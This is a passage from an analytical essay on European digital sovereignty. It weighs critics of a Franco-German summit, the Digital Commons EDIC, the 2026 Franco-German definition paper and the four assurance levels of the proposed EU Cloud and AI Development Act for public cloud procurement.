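Blankertz also objected to the Franco-German plan to make Europe a leader in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. She argued that large American companies influence which research counts as progress, so Europe will strengthen them if it tries to catch up on their terms, for example by buying more Nvidia chips. She contrasted this with China, where developers release more open models and many companies use them. The most tangible product of Franco-German cooperation at the summit was a text editor, shown in a promotional video. She suspected that most citizens would find it more useful than a frontier model.

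This part of her argument is less convincing. Chinese developers can give away good models because they spent heavily on training them, so China is not a good example of staying out of the race. And if Europe has no competitive models of its own, its companies will use foreign ones, as Ecosia was doing.

The governments could also reply that they had not ignored market power. All 27 signatories of the Berlin Declaration wrote that they must use their regulatory tools against "predatory practices" in markets such as AI and cloud. On the day of the summit, the Commission opened three investigations, two of them into whether the DMA should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Blankertz called this a sensible first step but doubted that the DMA alone could reverse the concentration of the cloud market. She suggested looking at structural separation, which could mean making a company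 run its cloud business separately from its software business.

Customers of the large companies agreed with her about the problem. Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE complained of abusive practices by dominant suppliers, and wanted the EU to treat a supplier as a gatekeeper whenever it could impose unfair conditions. A bank that has built hundreds of programs around one company's database has to accept a price increase, even if there are promising start-ups in Berlin. Cigref's president, Emmanuel Sardet, sat on the summit's competition panel, so this complaint did have a representative on the main stage.

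The four associations also asked for tax incentives for private companies that buy from European suppliers, and for a way to share experience of changing suppliers. Both measures would help with a problem Merz had left open, which is that each company bears the full cost of switching while others share the benefit.

They put Europe's dependence in business software and cloud services at close to €264 billion in 2025, a figure from the consultancy Asteres, and warned that it could reach €500 billion by 2032. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) later gave €264 billion as what the European Union spends each year, mostly on proprietary products. Readers could easily take that to mean public money, although the original estimate concerned sales between businesses.

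### Rights and the power to enforce them

*European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Hassel and Kitsch, 2025) criticised the summit for treating sovereignty as a question of how much infrastructure Europe can build rather than what it controls. For a lawyer, control includes being able to make a company obey the law.

Michal Czerniawski developed that idea in Verfassungsblog's *EU’s Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (3 December 2025). Sovereignty in the legal sense is the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. The EU has plenty of digital law, and most of it applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. But a company facing contradictory orders from two legal systems will probably obey the one with the more credible enforcement. When an American warrant conflicts with European data protection law, the European rule protects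 a patient's file only if the company fears European enforcement more. Czerniawski therefore thought the signatories would find it hard to keep their promise to shield sensitive data. He also criticised them for not recognising the role of fundamental rights and for committing too weakly to enforcement.

He is right about the wording on rights. The Declaration contains neither the phrase "fundamental rights" nor the word "privacy". Five years earlier, the member states had adopted the *Berlin Declaration on Digital Society and Value-based Digital Government* (2020), which put respect for fundamental rights and democratic values first among its principles and digital sovereignty fifth. The change in emphasis is clear, though the comparison is a little unfair because the 2020 text dealt with public services, where citizens' rights against the state are an obvious concern.

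However, Czerniawski goes too far in writing that the 2025 Declaration, apart from a brief mention of democratic values, refers to democracy only in connection with disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks. The EU Member States also included the protection of "our European democracies" in their definition of digital sovereignty and called for diverse and independent online media. Like nearly everything else in the text, these are aims rather than commitments.

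His complaint about enforcement needs more qualification. The signatories raised the subject three times: they counted "setting and enforcing our own legal framework" as part of digital sovereignty, wanted existing data rules applied effectively, and called for the use of regulatory tools on AI and cloud markets. But they named no law and did not say what any government would do to enforce one. Czerniawski points out that the EU relies on national authorities to enforce its data protection law, and that their capacities vary widely. The 27 signatories pay for those authorities and could have promised to hire more investigators without waiting for Brussels, at a tiny fraction of what a data centre costs. Their failure to promise this is more serious than the missing phrase.

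The governments could reasonably argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds them whenever they apply EU law, whether or not they repeat it in a political declaration. But that is less reassuring given that ministers spent part of the day calling for looser data protection and AI rules. Manger and Mishra (2025), in *Can Europe Build Digital Sovereignty While Safeguarding Its Rights Legacy?*, wrote that, according to rights organisations, politicians were increasingly using sovereignty to justify such rollbacks. They warned that people who lose trust in the rules may refuse to use the European identity wallet or AI in public services. Before the summit, a Franco-German citizens' forum in Lille had asked the leaders to put democratic values first, and said that sovereignty mattered more to its members than competitiveness (Deutsch-Französisches Bürgerforum, *Statement / Déclaration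 des Deutsch-Französischen Bürgerforums 2025*, 2025).

Czerniawski also made the tactical argument that if the EU bases its digital rules on internationally recognised human rights, it can better answer the charge of overreach when it applies those rules to foreign companies. This probably won't persuade the current American government. Two days after his article appeared, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on "the American people" (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026, *Toward European Digital Sovereignty*). The argument might be more useful in countries such as Canada or Japan, whose support the EU would want in a trade dispute.

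Regulators also need outside evidence of what the platforms are doing. In *Europe's Digital Sovereignty Has a Funding Gap*, Scott and Woods (2026) describe how much the EU relies on independent media, disinformation researchers and rights groups for this evidence, and how much these groups rely on American funding. If the funders withdrew, Europe would find it harder to enforce its own laws, and a new data centre in Lübbenau would not solve that problem.

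### Half an hour for civil society and the commons

Blankertz counted only two short contributions from civil society at the summit, both at the end of the panel on digital commons. She wrote that the speakers felt compelled to stress that they too "build solutions". She also reported that a representative of the digital commons who was due to join that panel was disinvited a week before the summit, but she did not name the person or give a reason.

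BMDS's *The Power of Digital Commons* lists seven speakers for the half-hour panel. Five were politicians or government officials. A sixth, Adriana Groh, co-directs the Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the upkeep of important open-source software with German public money. Only Corinne Cath, an expert on how digital infrastructure is governed, is listed without a government post or agency.

The German government had defended its approach before the summit. Rebecca Lenhard, a Green member of the parliamentary committee, said that civil society had been invited only because of public pressure, and asked how participants could influence the results. Jarzombek denied that there had been pressure, saying that a summit of only politicians and business people would have been strange. He confirmed that there would be no workshops, which he blamed on how much his French partners wanted to fit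 into one day. According to the Bundestag minutes, when Sonja Lemke of the Left party asked which organisations were on the list, he refused to name any because those he left out would complain.

In the Declaration signed that day, the 27 governments called for civil society and academia to take part in governing digital sovereignty "to ensure legitimacy". A one-day event could not hear everyone, though, and the government wanted to persuade industry. BMDS did list a side event where academics, civil society and policymakers could discuss competition policy and public-interest infrastructure, the subjects that most concerned Blankertz, but it was closed to the public and participants could not disclose who had said what.

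Open-source companies were more visible. The day before the summit, their European umbrella association, APELL, published the *Declaration of Digital Independence* (2025), in which more than 100 businesses, organisations and individuals told Merz and Macron that digital independence was possible. One of them was Dirk Schrödter, the digital minister of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, who was moving 25,000 government workplaces to open-source software. APELL and its French and German members also hired a magician for their pavilion, one of six in the exhibition.

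Wildberger and the French delegation stayed so long with SAP and Mistral that they had time only for a handshake and a few kind words at the open-source pavilion, Wölbert wrote in *Analysis of the Digital Sovereignty Summit*. Government sources also told him that draft programmes had included ZenDiS, openDesk's coordinator, but the final one did not.

Wölbert was angriest about the Declaration's sentence on open source, which he thought portrayed the software as typically insecure and unreliable. His reading goes too far, because any ministry should demand high security standards from its suppliers. But the Declaration held only open-source software to that standard, while closed software just had to be reliable. This is hard to defend, because closed software is harder for a buyer to inspect.

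Wölbert and Blankertz disagree about what Merz said. Blankertz wrote that neither leader mentioned the commons consortium or the open-source initiatives. Wölbert heard Merz name openDesk and ZenDiS, and say that the Chancellery already used parts of openDesk. Blankertz may have meant only the consortium and the open letter.

An American ban on updates would expose the weakness of Delos and Bleu, and the argument for open source is strong here. If the company behind an open-source office suite fails or falls under sanctions, its competitors already have the code and may lawfully continue the work. But somebody still has to pay the programmers, and some of that money is American. According to *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)*, *Europas Cybersicherheit hängt an den USA*, an analysis by the Berlin think tank SWP, found that Washington supports the security of open-source software and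 funds a database of known software flaws.

### The digital commons consortium

The four-country consortium for digital commons, officially the Digital Commons EDIC, is meant to share this kind of work. Its founders applied in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) approved it on 29 October, three weeks before the summit publicised it.

The consortium has its seat in Paris and can sign contracts, own intellectual property and go to court in its own name. Members are liable for its debts only up to the amount they have contributed. This makes joining fairly safe but limits how much a lender would trust the consortium.

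If the Dutch and Italian governments both need software for video meetings, they can pay for one program through the consortium instead of two. The European Commission says jointly developed software gets an open-source licence by default, so a Polish town could use the program without paying for a licence, and a company in Lyon could sell support for it.

In Digital Commons EDIC's *Regain digital power* (2025), the founders promised a lasting way to fund such software but gave no sum. They formally launched the consortium in The Hague on 11 December, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC Officially Established*. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, announced in *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) that by April 2026 Luxembourg had become a full member, and six more countries and the Belgian region of Flanders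 had joined as observers. The members appointed Laurent Rojey, a French official, as director. He had set up a programme whose digital tools 27,000 municipalities now use.

The consortium's first projects were a "100 Day Challenge" to build compatible open-source components and a pilot for a European Sovereign Tech Fund. The fund would support software that other programs are built on, which users rarely see and therefore rarely pay for. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* gave developers until 30 November 2026 to suggest which technologies mattered most, so the agency was still finding out what the fund should pay for a year after the summit. The consortium's planned results for 2027 are mostly services, such as an advice centre and an annual report.

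The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, saw the same gap between aims and means across European digital policy. In January 2026 Chimits and colleagues wrote that governments agreed on the problem but had not yet created the instruments to address it. For example, member states were still divided over the cloud certificate. Some put legal independence first, while others wanted the best protection against Russian and Chinese hackers, which American companies currently provide. The think tank expected new laws to take effect only in 2028. Like Merz and Macron, it thought sovereignty was worth paying for, and it compared the expense with defence spending.

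Part of this criticism was out of date by June, when the Commission proposed CADA and published an open-source strategy. The instruments that the Institut Montaigne had said were missing now existed, but mostly as drafts. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026) wrote in *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* that open source was now at the centre of EU digital policy for the first time. But the French free-software association April objected in *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026) that the Commission still refused to give free software priority in the public sector.

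### Would European companies behave better?

Blankertz asked whether European companies would behave any differently from American ones once governments had loosened the rules and venture capital played a larger role. She did not answer, but she was plainly sceptical, with some reason. In September 2025 the Commission had opened a competition investigation into whether SAP made it too hard for customers to buy maintenance and support for its business software from rivals. The investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but customers can evidently have concerns about a German software company as well as American ones.

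EuroStack, an industry initiative for European digital infrastructure, thinks ownership matters more. In the *Offener Brief* (2026), its board told Merz that a continent dependent on foreign providers for basic digital services can be coerced, and that favouring European technology is the least any economic power would do. The signatories include Cristina Caffarra, who spoke on the summit's cloud panel, and the heads of Nextcloud and Proton, whose companies would gain from such a preference. They did not explain what would stop a European supplier from exploiting customers who had no alternative.

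Manger and Mishra feared that a proprietary European dependency would replace the American one, and considered open source the only viable way to avoid this. Yet re:publica's *The Limits of Openness in Europe's Digital Sovereignty Agenda* (2026), the announcement of a May 2026 panel with Blankertz, cautions that open infrastructure doesn't solve everything either. Amazon, for example, has earned a lot of money by renting out open-source databases that other people wrote. An open licence lets a customer leave a provider, but it doesn't prevent the company with the most data centres from winning most of the business.

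Open-source companies asked for less than EuroStack did. SUSE's *An Open Letter from Europe's Open Source Industry* opposed bans on proprietary or non-European software and called for buyers to genuinely consider the sovereign alternative. Nextcloud signed this letter as well, so the two camps overlap. The four associations of business users also wanted a European preference, but insisted that European and foreign suppliers follow the same rules.

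European ownership does not always keep data away from foreign courts, either. Czerniawski cites *The King v. OVH Canada*, in which an Ontario court upheld an order for the French provider OVHcloud to give police customer data stored outside Canada. Having a Canadian subsidiary was enough to make the company subject to the order.

EuroStack has the better argument about sanctions, because a European company with its own software and little American business could keep serving someone under US sanctions. But a customer can predict little from a supplier's ownership about its future prices or how it will treat personal data, so Blankertz and the business users are right to rely on competition and law for those problems. A ministry worried about both sanctions and supplier behaviour needs a European supplier that it can realistically replace.

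## Which suppliers count as European and whether governments should prefer them

Which suppliers count as European depends on the buyer's goal. If a ministry wants protection from American warrants or sanctions, it should look at who owns the supplier. If it wants to build up European industry, it should ask where the engineers work and where the profits go. If it mainly wants to avoid lock-in, it should find out how quickly it could switch suppliers, which has little to do with the supplier's nationality.

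The positions taken around the summit differed on three questions: whether governments should prefer European suppliers, whether the EU should loosen its digital rules or enforce them, and whether any of this makes Europe less dependent. A procurement officer would have needed a test of which suppliers count as European to follow either Macron or Merz on the first question.

A preference for European suppliers also gives others a reason to look European. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate "European Sovereign Cloud" in Brandenburg, with its own German company and staff in the EU. It would count as European if the rule were based on server location, but not if it were based on ownership, because Amazon is American.

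### What France and Germany agreed in June 2026

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the joint task force's answer, defines digital sovereignty as the capability and capacity to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies including hardware" independently and securely, so that a state, an administration or a private organisation has the final say over its own activities. This is more demanding than the Declaration, under which a country could be sovereign by choosing freely among foreign products that it uses, and perhaps adapts, but does not develop or provide.

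France and Germany then set out six dimensions.

1. Users can enforce their conditions on a supplier by legal, political or economic means. One way is to choose a provider whose top holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country.
2. Europeans have the research, skills and staff to design and run the technology.
3. The product creates economic value in Europe. Possible indicators are the location of employees, of research and of operational control.
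4. The most sensitive data has protection against hackers and extraterritorial law.
5. Customers can change provider or technology "within reasonable time and financial expenditure".
6. Critical infrastructure is under domestic control and in future relies mainly on suppliers from EU countries.

The list covers the positions of nearly everyone who spoke in Berlin. Its third dimension includes Macron's industrial policy, and its fifth includes Wildberger's principle of choice. The first and fourth deal with sanctions and warrants.

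The dimensions are hard to combine into one assessment. The governments wrote that strengths in one dimension can, "depending on the context", compensate for deficits in others. They gave no weights or minimum scores, so two ministries could assess the same supplier and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Offsetting makes sense for some pairs of dimensions. A product built by few European engineers may still be a good choice if the customer can replace it within a month. Offsetting makes much less sense for protection against foreign orders, because employing 5,000 people in Munich does not protect a supplier from an American warrant it must obey. France and Germany partly anticipated this, since they wanted requirements to become stricter as the risk rises. A ministry would accept more dependence in software for canteen menus than for police records. But France and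 Germany did not say that offsetting stops at some level of risk, as it probably should for police records.

The task force was also supposed to define what counts as a European digital service. A government could use the paper to decide what to measure, but the paper sets no threshold for qualifying as European. For example, it suggests that heavy reliance on European technology suppliers may illustrate a service's contribution to the European economy, but doesn't specify how heavy that reliance must be.

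France and Germany want to keep working with "trusted international partners" that respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law, protect data properly, and meet Europe's requirements for digital sovereignty. They did not name any such countries or rule out the United States. Being open to foreign partners suits Germany, which later acquired special rights in the Canadian AI company Cohere.

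The second passage exempts private buyers, who make up most of the market. France and Germany wrote that they did not want to impose conditions on what companies buy, and offered them the paper as a voluntary way to assess their dependencies. Merz took the same position in Berlin.

MLex's *Germany, France agree definition of digital sovereignty, relaunch tech forum* (2026) reported that the two governments wanted other EU countries to support the definition and put it into law. They had meant the paper to inform the Commission's thinking on the Cloud and AI Development Act, but the Commission had proposed that act two weeks earlier, with a test that works quite differently.

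### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

CADA is part of the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026, which also includes a revision of the EU's chips law and an open-source software strategy. Adshead (2026), in *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle*, described the package's aim as a European technology industry that extends from hardware to services.

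In its proposal, the Commission justified the act by citing European providers' share of the cloud market, which fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. It said three companies from outside the EU control more than 70 per cent. Much of the act is about building data centres faster, since the Commission wants to triple Europe's capacity within five to seven years. The part relevant to European preference is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria, and the table gives the main ones.

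| Level | Who may control the provider | Main demands on the service | Software from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, if the provider has its seat in the EU | Servers and customer data stay in the EU unless the buyer wants otherwise. The provider assesses itself. | Yes |
| 2 | Anyone, if safeguards prevent foreign access, foreign shutdowns and compliance with foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support are in the EU. An independent auditor checks the service. | Yes, with code audits and a plan for replacing it |
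| 3 | Only Europeans, or owners from a country the Commission has recognised | As level 2, and the staff are EU citizens. | As level 2 |
| 4 | Only Europeans | As level 3, with the highest cybersecurity certificate. | Only if no foreign company controls its development |

Under CADA, a provider has to meet every criterion of its level and of all the levels below. This is the biggest difference from the Franco-German paper. A provider with an American parent company cannot qualify for level 3, however many people it employs in Europe.

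At every level, including the lowest, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country has no law requiring it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Such a law would give that government's hackers a head start in exploiting the flaws. China has had one since 2021, so the Commission has in effect shut Chinese-controlled providers out of European public contracts without mentioning China. American providers face no comparable obstacle at level 1.

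The exception at level 3 resembles the Franco-German idea of trusted partners, but with firmer conditions. The Commission could recognise only countries that protect personal data adequately, keep their own cloud markets and public tenders open to Europeans, and do not block the supply of advanced technology. These countries must also have no power to force a provider to interrupt a service or to enforce sanctions that European law does not accept.

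The United States would have trouble meeting several of these conditions. Virkkunen said that because of the CLOUD Act "it is difficult for American companies to reach level 3", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. She also wanted to make sure that nobody could activate a "kill switch". A strict reading of the condition on sanctions might also disqualify friendlier countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, where companies must obey national sanctions laws even when the EU has not adopted the same measures. The Commission would have to either interpret the condition generously or recognise very few countries.

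### Which purchases CADA would bind

A government would not choose the level freely for each contract. It would work through a procedure.

1. Within a year of the act's entry into force, each member state lists the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". These may be in sectors such as health, energy and public administration, or in policing, justice and defence.
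2. For each of them it decides whether level 2, 3 or 4 is appropriate. It weighs how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state obtained it, and what an interruption would do.
3. It sends the results to the Commission, which can impose a different level if it finds the state's choice inappropriate.
4. If an authority's existing service falls short, the authority has to move to another within a reasonable period of at most 12 months.

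Every other public activity needs only level 1. The states would repeat the exercise every two years.

An authority may depart from the required level when no recognised service meets its needs and no reasonable alternative exists, when a similar tender in the previous year attracted no suitable bids, or when compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The Commission did not say what cost is disproportionate, so a ministry that does not want to switch suppliers could use this exception to keep its current one, at least until someone challenges its figures.

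Private companies are mostly free, but less so than in the Franco-German paper. Firms in critical sectors, such as banks and energy suppliers, may carry out similar assessments voluntarily. In special circumstances the Commission could make the assessment compulsory and specify what the firms must do about the risks. It could do this without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. In *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), the law firm Jones Day tells its clients to watch for such an extension to the private sector.

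The assurance levels are based only on risk, but a separate rule in the act comes closer to a European preference. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, authorities would have to give bidders some credit for contributing to the European technology industry, for instance by using European chips or software. This credit must be "ancillary and not decisive". The Commission probably meant that an authority may give such criteria a small weight, say 5 points in 100, which could still decide a close contest, although read literally the phrase would prevent the credit from ever helping a bidder win. That would be a mild clause that Merz could have accepted in Berlin. Member states would also aim to award at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies.

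By early December 2026 none of this was law, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still had to agree on a text. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) described Parliament's resolution of January 2026 as a "strong call" for technological sovereignty. In November members of Parliament wanted CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the act as legislation in progress. Jones Day expected adoption in late 2027 and thought the core of the framework was highly likely to survive.

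If that timetable holds, the rules would apply from about the end of 2028. Authorities that move after the first assessments would all have done so by about the end of 2029, four years after the summit.

### Three suppliers under both tests

Suppose an interior ministry wants to put its email and case files in the cloud and receives three offers. The first is from an American provider with a data centre, a subsidiary and staff in the EU. The second is from a European operator that runs Microsoft's software in its own data centre, as Delos and Bleu do. The third is from a company based and owned in Europe, which builds its cloud on open-source software but uses machines that contain American chips.

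The table roughly rates each offer on the six Franco-German dimensions and gives the highest CADA level the offer could probably reach. The ratings are judgements, since France and Germany did not publish a scoring method.

| | American provider's EU data centre | Microsoft software, European operator | Wholly European cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to enforce conditions | Weak | Strong | Strong |
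| Research and skills | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Economic value in Europe | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Protection of sensitive data | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Ease of replacement | Mixed | Weak | Strong |
| Infrastructure under domestic control | Weak | Mixed | Mixed |
| Highest likely CADA level | 1, perhaps 2 | 3 | 3, perhaps 4 |

The American provider can easily reach level 1. Whether it can reach level 2 depends on how strict the auditors are. It has to show that safeguards *prevent* its parent company or the American government from reading the data or disrupting the service. It could stop them from reading the data by letting the ministry alone hold the encryption keys, at least for files that the cloud only stores. Disruption is harder to prevent, because the subsidiary's software comes from the parent, which would have to stop supplying it if the American government imposed sanctions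 on the ministry. A strict auditor would fail the service over this, while a lenient one might accept a contract, a copy of the code and an emergency plan.

The European operator of Microsoft's software can probably reach level 3, because foreign software is acceptable at that level. The operator must block any remote feature that could disrupt the system, have the security-relevant parts of the code audited, and keep a documented plan for replacing the software if the supplier fails or a foreign government restricts it. It does not have to carry out the plan or show that the replacement works.

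But at level 3, technical support may come only from people who live in the EU and from companies without foreign control. When a serious fault appears deep in the software, the people who understand it best work for Microsoft, so the operator could not let them provide support. Auditors would also check whether anyone influences the operator's strategic decisions through "commercial links". A company whose whole business is to run one supplier's product might have to explain why that supplier has no such influence.

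At level 4 the operator fails outright, since Microsoft decides how the software develops and which security flaws to repair first.

A European cloud provider reaches level 3 if it effectively separates any subsidiary outside Europe, such as one in Canada, from the European parent. A lack of such separation led an Ontario court to order OVHcloud to hand over data.

Level 4 is less certain, even for this supplier. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026), a briefing by a lobbying consultancy, mentions the argument that no supplier can reach it without full control of the chips. This is wrong as stated, because the Commission expressly left hardware out of the criteria, but a version of it may be right. Chips come with firmware and drivers, which are software, and an American company usually writes those for AI processors. Open-source programs raise a similar doubt. Anyone may copy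 and change the code of the Linux operating system, but engineers at American companies do much of the work on it. The Commission counts an ability to "materially influence" a program's development as control, and if an auditor took that literally, no supplier would qualify for level 4.

The two tests differ most in how they treat a weakness. Under the Franco-German paper, the ministry could decide that excellent data protection makes up for the difficulty of leaving Microsoft, and buy the second offer even for its most sensitive files. CADA would forbid that purchase if the ministry had put those files at level 4. For an ordinary purchase, such as a system for booking meeting rooms, the Franco-German paper would count the American provider's ownership against it, though other strengths might outweigh this. CADA would let the provider compete on equal terms, because ownership plays almost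 no role at level 1.

The Franco-German paper and CADA also treat lock-in differently. If the wholly European cloud used its own closed software and was expensive to leave, the ministry would have to mark it down under the paper. The cloud could still reach level 3 or 4 under CADA, because the criteria do not include how easily a customer can leave a European provider. The Commission relies on another law, the Data Act, for that. A ministry that chose a cloud by its CADA level alone could therefore end up with the kind of European dependency that Manger and Mishra feared.

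### The case against a European preference

An association of large US technology companies immediately called CADA "progressive market shutdown", FleishmanHillard reported. The law firm Hogan Lovells disagrees in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, writing that the Commission chose a risk-based approach rather than excluding foreign providers. Each description fits part of the act. Levels 1 and 2 are open to American companies on paper. Levels 3 and 4 exclude them because of who owns them, though the Commission could open level 3 to them by recognising the United States.

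The legal objection to preferring European suppliers is strongest when the preference depends on ownership. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. For the contracts it covers, a government may not treat one locally established supplier worse than another because of foreign ownership. If an American company's Frankfurt subsidiary met every technical criterion of level 3 but lost such a contract because of its parent, it could argue that the EU had broken this rule.

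The EU has a defence, since the agreement allows exceptions for essential security interests and for measures necessary to protect public order. That is probably why the words "public order" recur throughout the Commission's draft. The EU would still have to show that the exclusion was necessary, and the United States could point to the Commission's own level 2, where safeguards are supposed to control the same risks without a ban. The EU would reply that safeguards cannot release a parent company from the law of its country. This argument seems convincing for police files, but it would be much less so for school timetables if a member state put them at level 3.

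The United States could retaliate without waiting for a ruling. In December 2025 Trump's trade representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies, and named SAP, Mistral and Capgemini among the European firms that could face fees or restrictions in return. SAP earns about a third of its revenue in the United States. Such retaliation would hurt some of the companies that a preference is meant to help. They would lose customers immediately, while the European orders would arrive over years.

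Several member states had doubts about this approach before CADA existed. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland had opposed the ownership rule in the cloud certificate, and the Nordic and Baltic countries had joined the Dutch in warning against a European preference. Even if all eight countries opposed levels 3 and 4, they could not block the act alone, because a blocking minority in the Council needs more than 35 per cent of the EU's population and they have about 12 per cent. With Germany they would reach roughly 30 per cent and would still need another large country, such as Poland. Germany's position therefore matters a great deal, and its government has signed a paper that both supports European suppliers and insists on respect for trade agreements.

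Cost is the objection that should worry a finance minister most. A European service may cost more, and the provider will pass on the price of its audits. An authority that switches also has to move its data and rewrite programs that depend on the old system, and this migration can easily be the largest expense. In the spring of 2026 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, otherwise let the Commission's proposal proceed but said that migration costs affected the total and belonged in the summary of costs and benefits.

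The deadline makes this worse, because CADA would give an authority 12 months for a switch that Pröll expected to take three to five years. Some authorities will argue that the cost is disproportionate, and others may rush the move and lose data or leave citizens waiting for their benefits. Allowing more time for complicated systems would be an easy amendment and would remove one of the better arguments for using the exception.

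Officials could also lose good tools. A tax office required to use level 3 could not rent a new American AI model from the developer's own cloud to look for fraud. It could use the model only if the developer licensed it to a European operator, which some developers may refuse to do. Moving from a well-defended American service to a poorly defended European one would also lower the risk of a warrant but raise the risk of a break-in, which is more common.

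The Commission requires cybersecurity certificates from level 2 up to prevent this, and the exceptions would let an authority keep a tool that nobody in Europe can match. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against a badly run transition than against the framework.

Together, these arguments are strong against preferring European suppliers for every purchase, but much weaker against preferring them for a small number of critical systems. A government that paid 20 per cent more for every library catalogue in the country would mostly be subsidising an industry. That may be worth doing, but it has to be justified as industrial policy, because sanctions have little to do with it.

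### Would CADA change much?

Zuzanna Warso, of the think tank Open Future, and Kristina Irion, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, made almost the opposite complaint in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, published in November 2026. They concluded that the act was more "likely to preserve the status quo" than to help build a European alternative.

Warso and Irion's main point is that about 70 per cent of public activities would stay at level 1 because they would not count as contributing to public order, and no government would have to examine whether they needed a higher level. At level 1, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could continue much as before. Warso and Irion also think that level 2 leaves room for American companies' "sovereign cloud" arrangements, and they worry that the levels will be treated as maximums. If a town wanted a European provider for its ordinary files,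 lawyers for a losing American bidder might argue that the law requires only level 1.

Under the exception for recognised countries, the Commission alone would propose which countries to recognise, and it also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. An American government could plausibly ask for recognition in return for lower tariffs on cars. Open Future wants a public consultation before any recognition and a published assessment of each condition. Eurosmart (2026), which represents European makers of digital security products and supports the framework, asks for regular reviews of such decisions in case ownership or politics change.

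However, some of Open Future's remedies would strengthen the opponents' legal case. Warso and Irion would prefer to drop the public-order threshold, so that any authority could demand a high level. But the EU's best defence under the procurement agreement is that it excludes foreign owners only where public order requires it. Warso and Irion's fallback, a broad definition of public order, carries less legal risk, but it would weaken this defence more as the definition broadens.

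The American association and Open Future make incompatible claims about the size of the effect, though they are partly discussing different purchases. The association focuses on the top of the scale and the direction of policy, and Open Future on what most authorities buy.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked its members, who include American companies, how much existing public cloud procurement would have to move or go out to tender again. The possible answers were about 1 per cent if only level 4 mattered, 10 per cent for levels 3 and 4, 30 per cent for levels 2 to 4, and all of it if even level 1 forced changes. These are answer options, not findings, but 30 per cent fits Open Future's estimate that 70 per cent would stay at level 1.

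If spending divided in the same way, American companies would lose access to 10 per cent of public cloud spending if auditors accept them at level 2, and to 30 per cent if auditors do not. Suppose, for illustration, that public bodies buy a fifth of all cloud services in Europe. Even if European providers won every contract closed to American companies, their share of the whole market would rise from 15 per cent to 17 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second. The larger gain would be a real improvement and the smaller one would be hard to notice, but neither would shut American companies out of the market.

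On these numbers, Open Future's argument about market share is the stronger one. CADA could still serve the Commission's other aim of protecting critical systems, since a foreign ministry's email would be safer even if market shares hardly changed. But CADA alone is unlikely to give suppliers the anchor customer Merz spoke of.

Several kinds of evidence would settle the dispute better than these estimates, most importantly the share of spending that member states classify at each level. The 70 per cent figure counts activities, not money, and could mislead in either direction, since one national health system may spend more on cloud services than a thousand small towns. The American association was right to be alarmed if states put half their spending at level 3 or above, while Open Future was right if they put nearly all of it at levels 1 and 2.

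The second is the first audit of an American-owned service at level 2. A pass would open the largest disputed part of the market, and the auditor's reasons would show what "prevent" means in practice. After that, it would help to know how often authorities use the exceptions. If many claim disproportionate cost, either the opponents were right about prices or the authorities did not try very hard to move. Comparing what similar authorities paid to move could show which explanation is right.

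The Commission plans to collect some of this. Its proposed indicators include the number of services audited at levels 2 to 4, the yearly value of public contracts for sovereign cloud services, and European providers' share of cloud revenue. It wants that share to be higher by 2035 but has set no figure. The contract indicator could overstate progress. If the Commission counts level 2 as sovereign and American subsidiaries pass the audit, the value of "sovereign" contracts could double while the same three companies keep the business. The Commission would need to publish the figures by level and by ultimate owner to show whether this had happened.

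France could provide evidence on cost sooner, because its departments already have experience with SecNumCloud, whose ownership limits are much like those of level 3. It could compare what the departments paid, how many bids they received and how long the moves took. The other 26 governments would learn more about the cost of a European preference from that comparison than from more position papers, and they could have it before they vote.

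## Whether to loosen digital rules or enforce them

France and Germany wanted the DMA to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, which CADA's levels do not measure. At the summit they asked the Commission to apply the DMA to cloud services and to examine AI as well. On the same day they backed looser rules on AI and personal data. Agence Europe's *Paris and Berlin agree to call for targeted adjustments* reports their message that European law should help put Europe at the forefront of innovation and that the EU should tackle the abuses of online platforms.

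### Why the two leaders saw no contradiction

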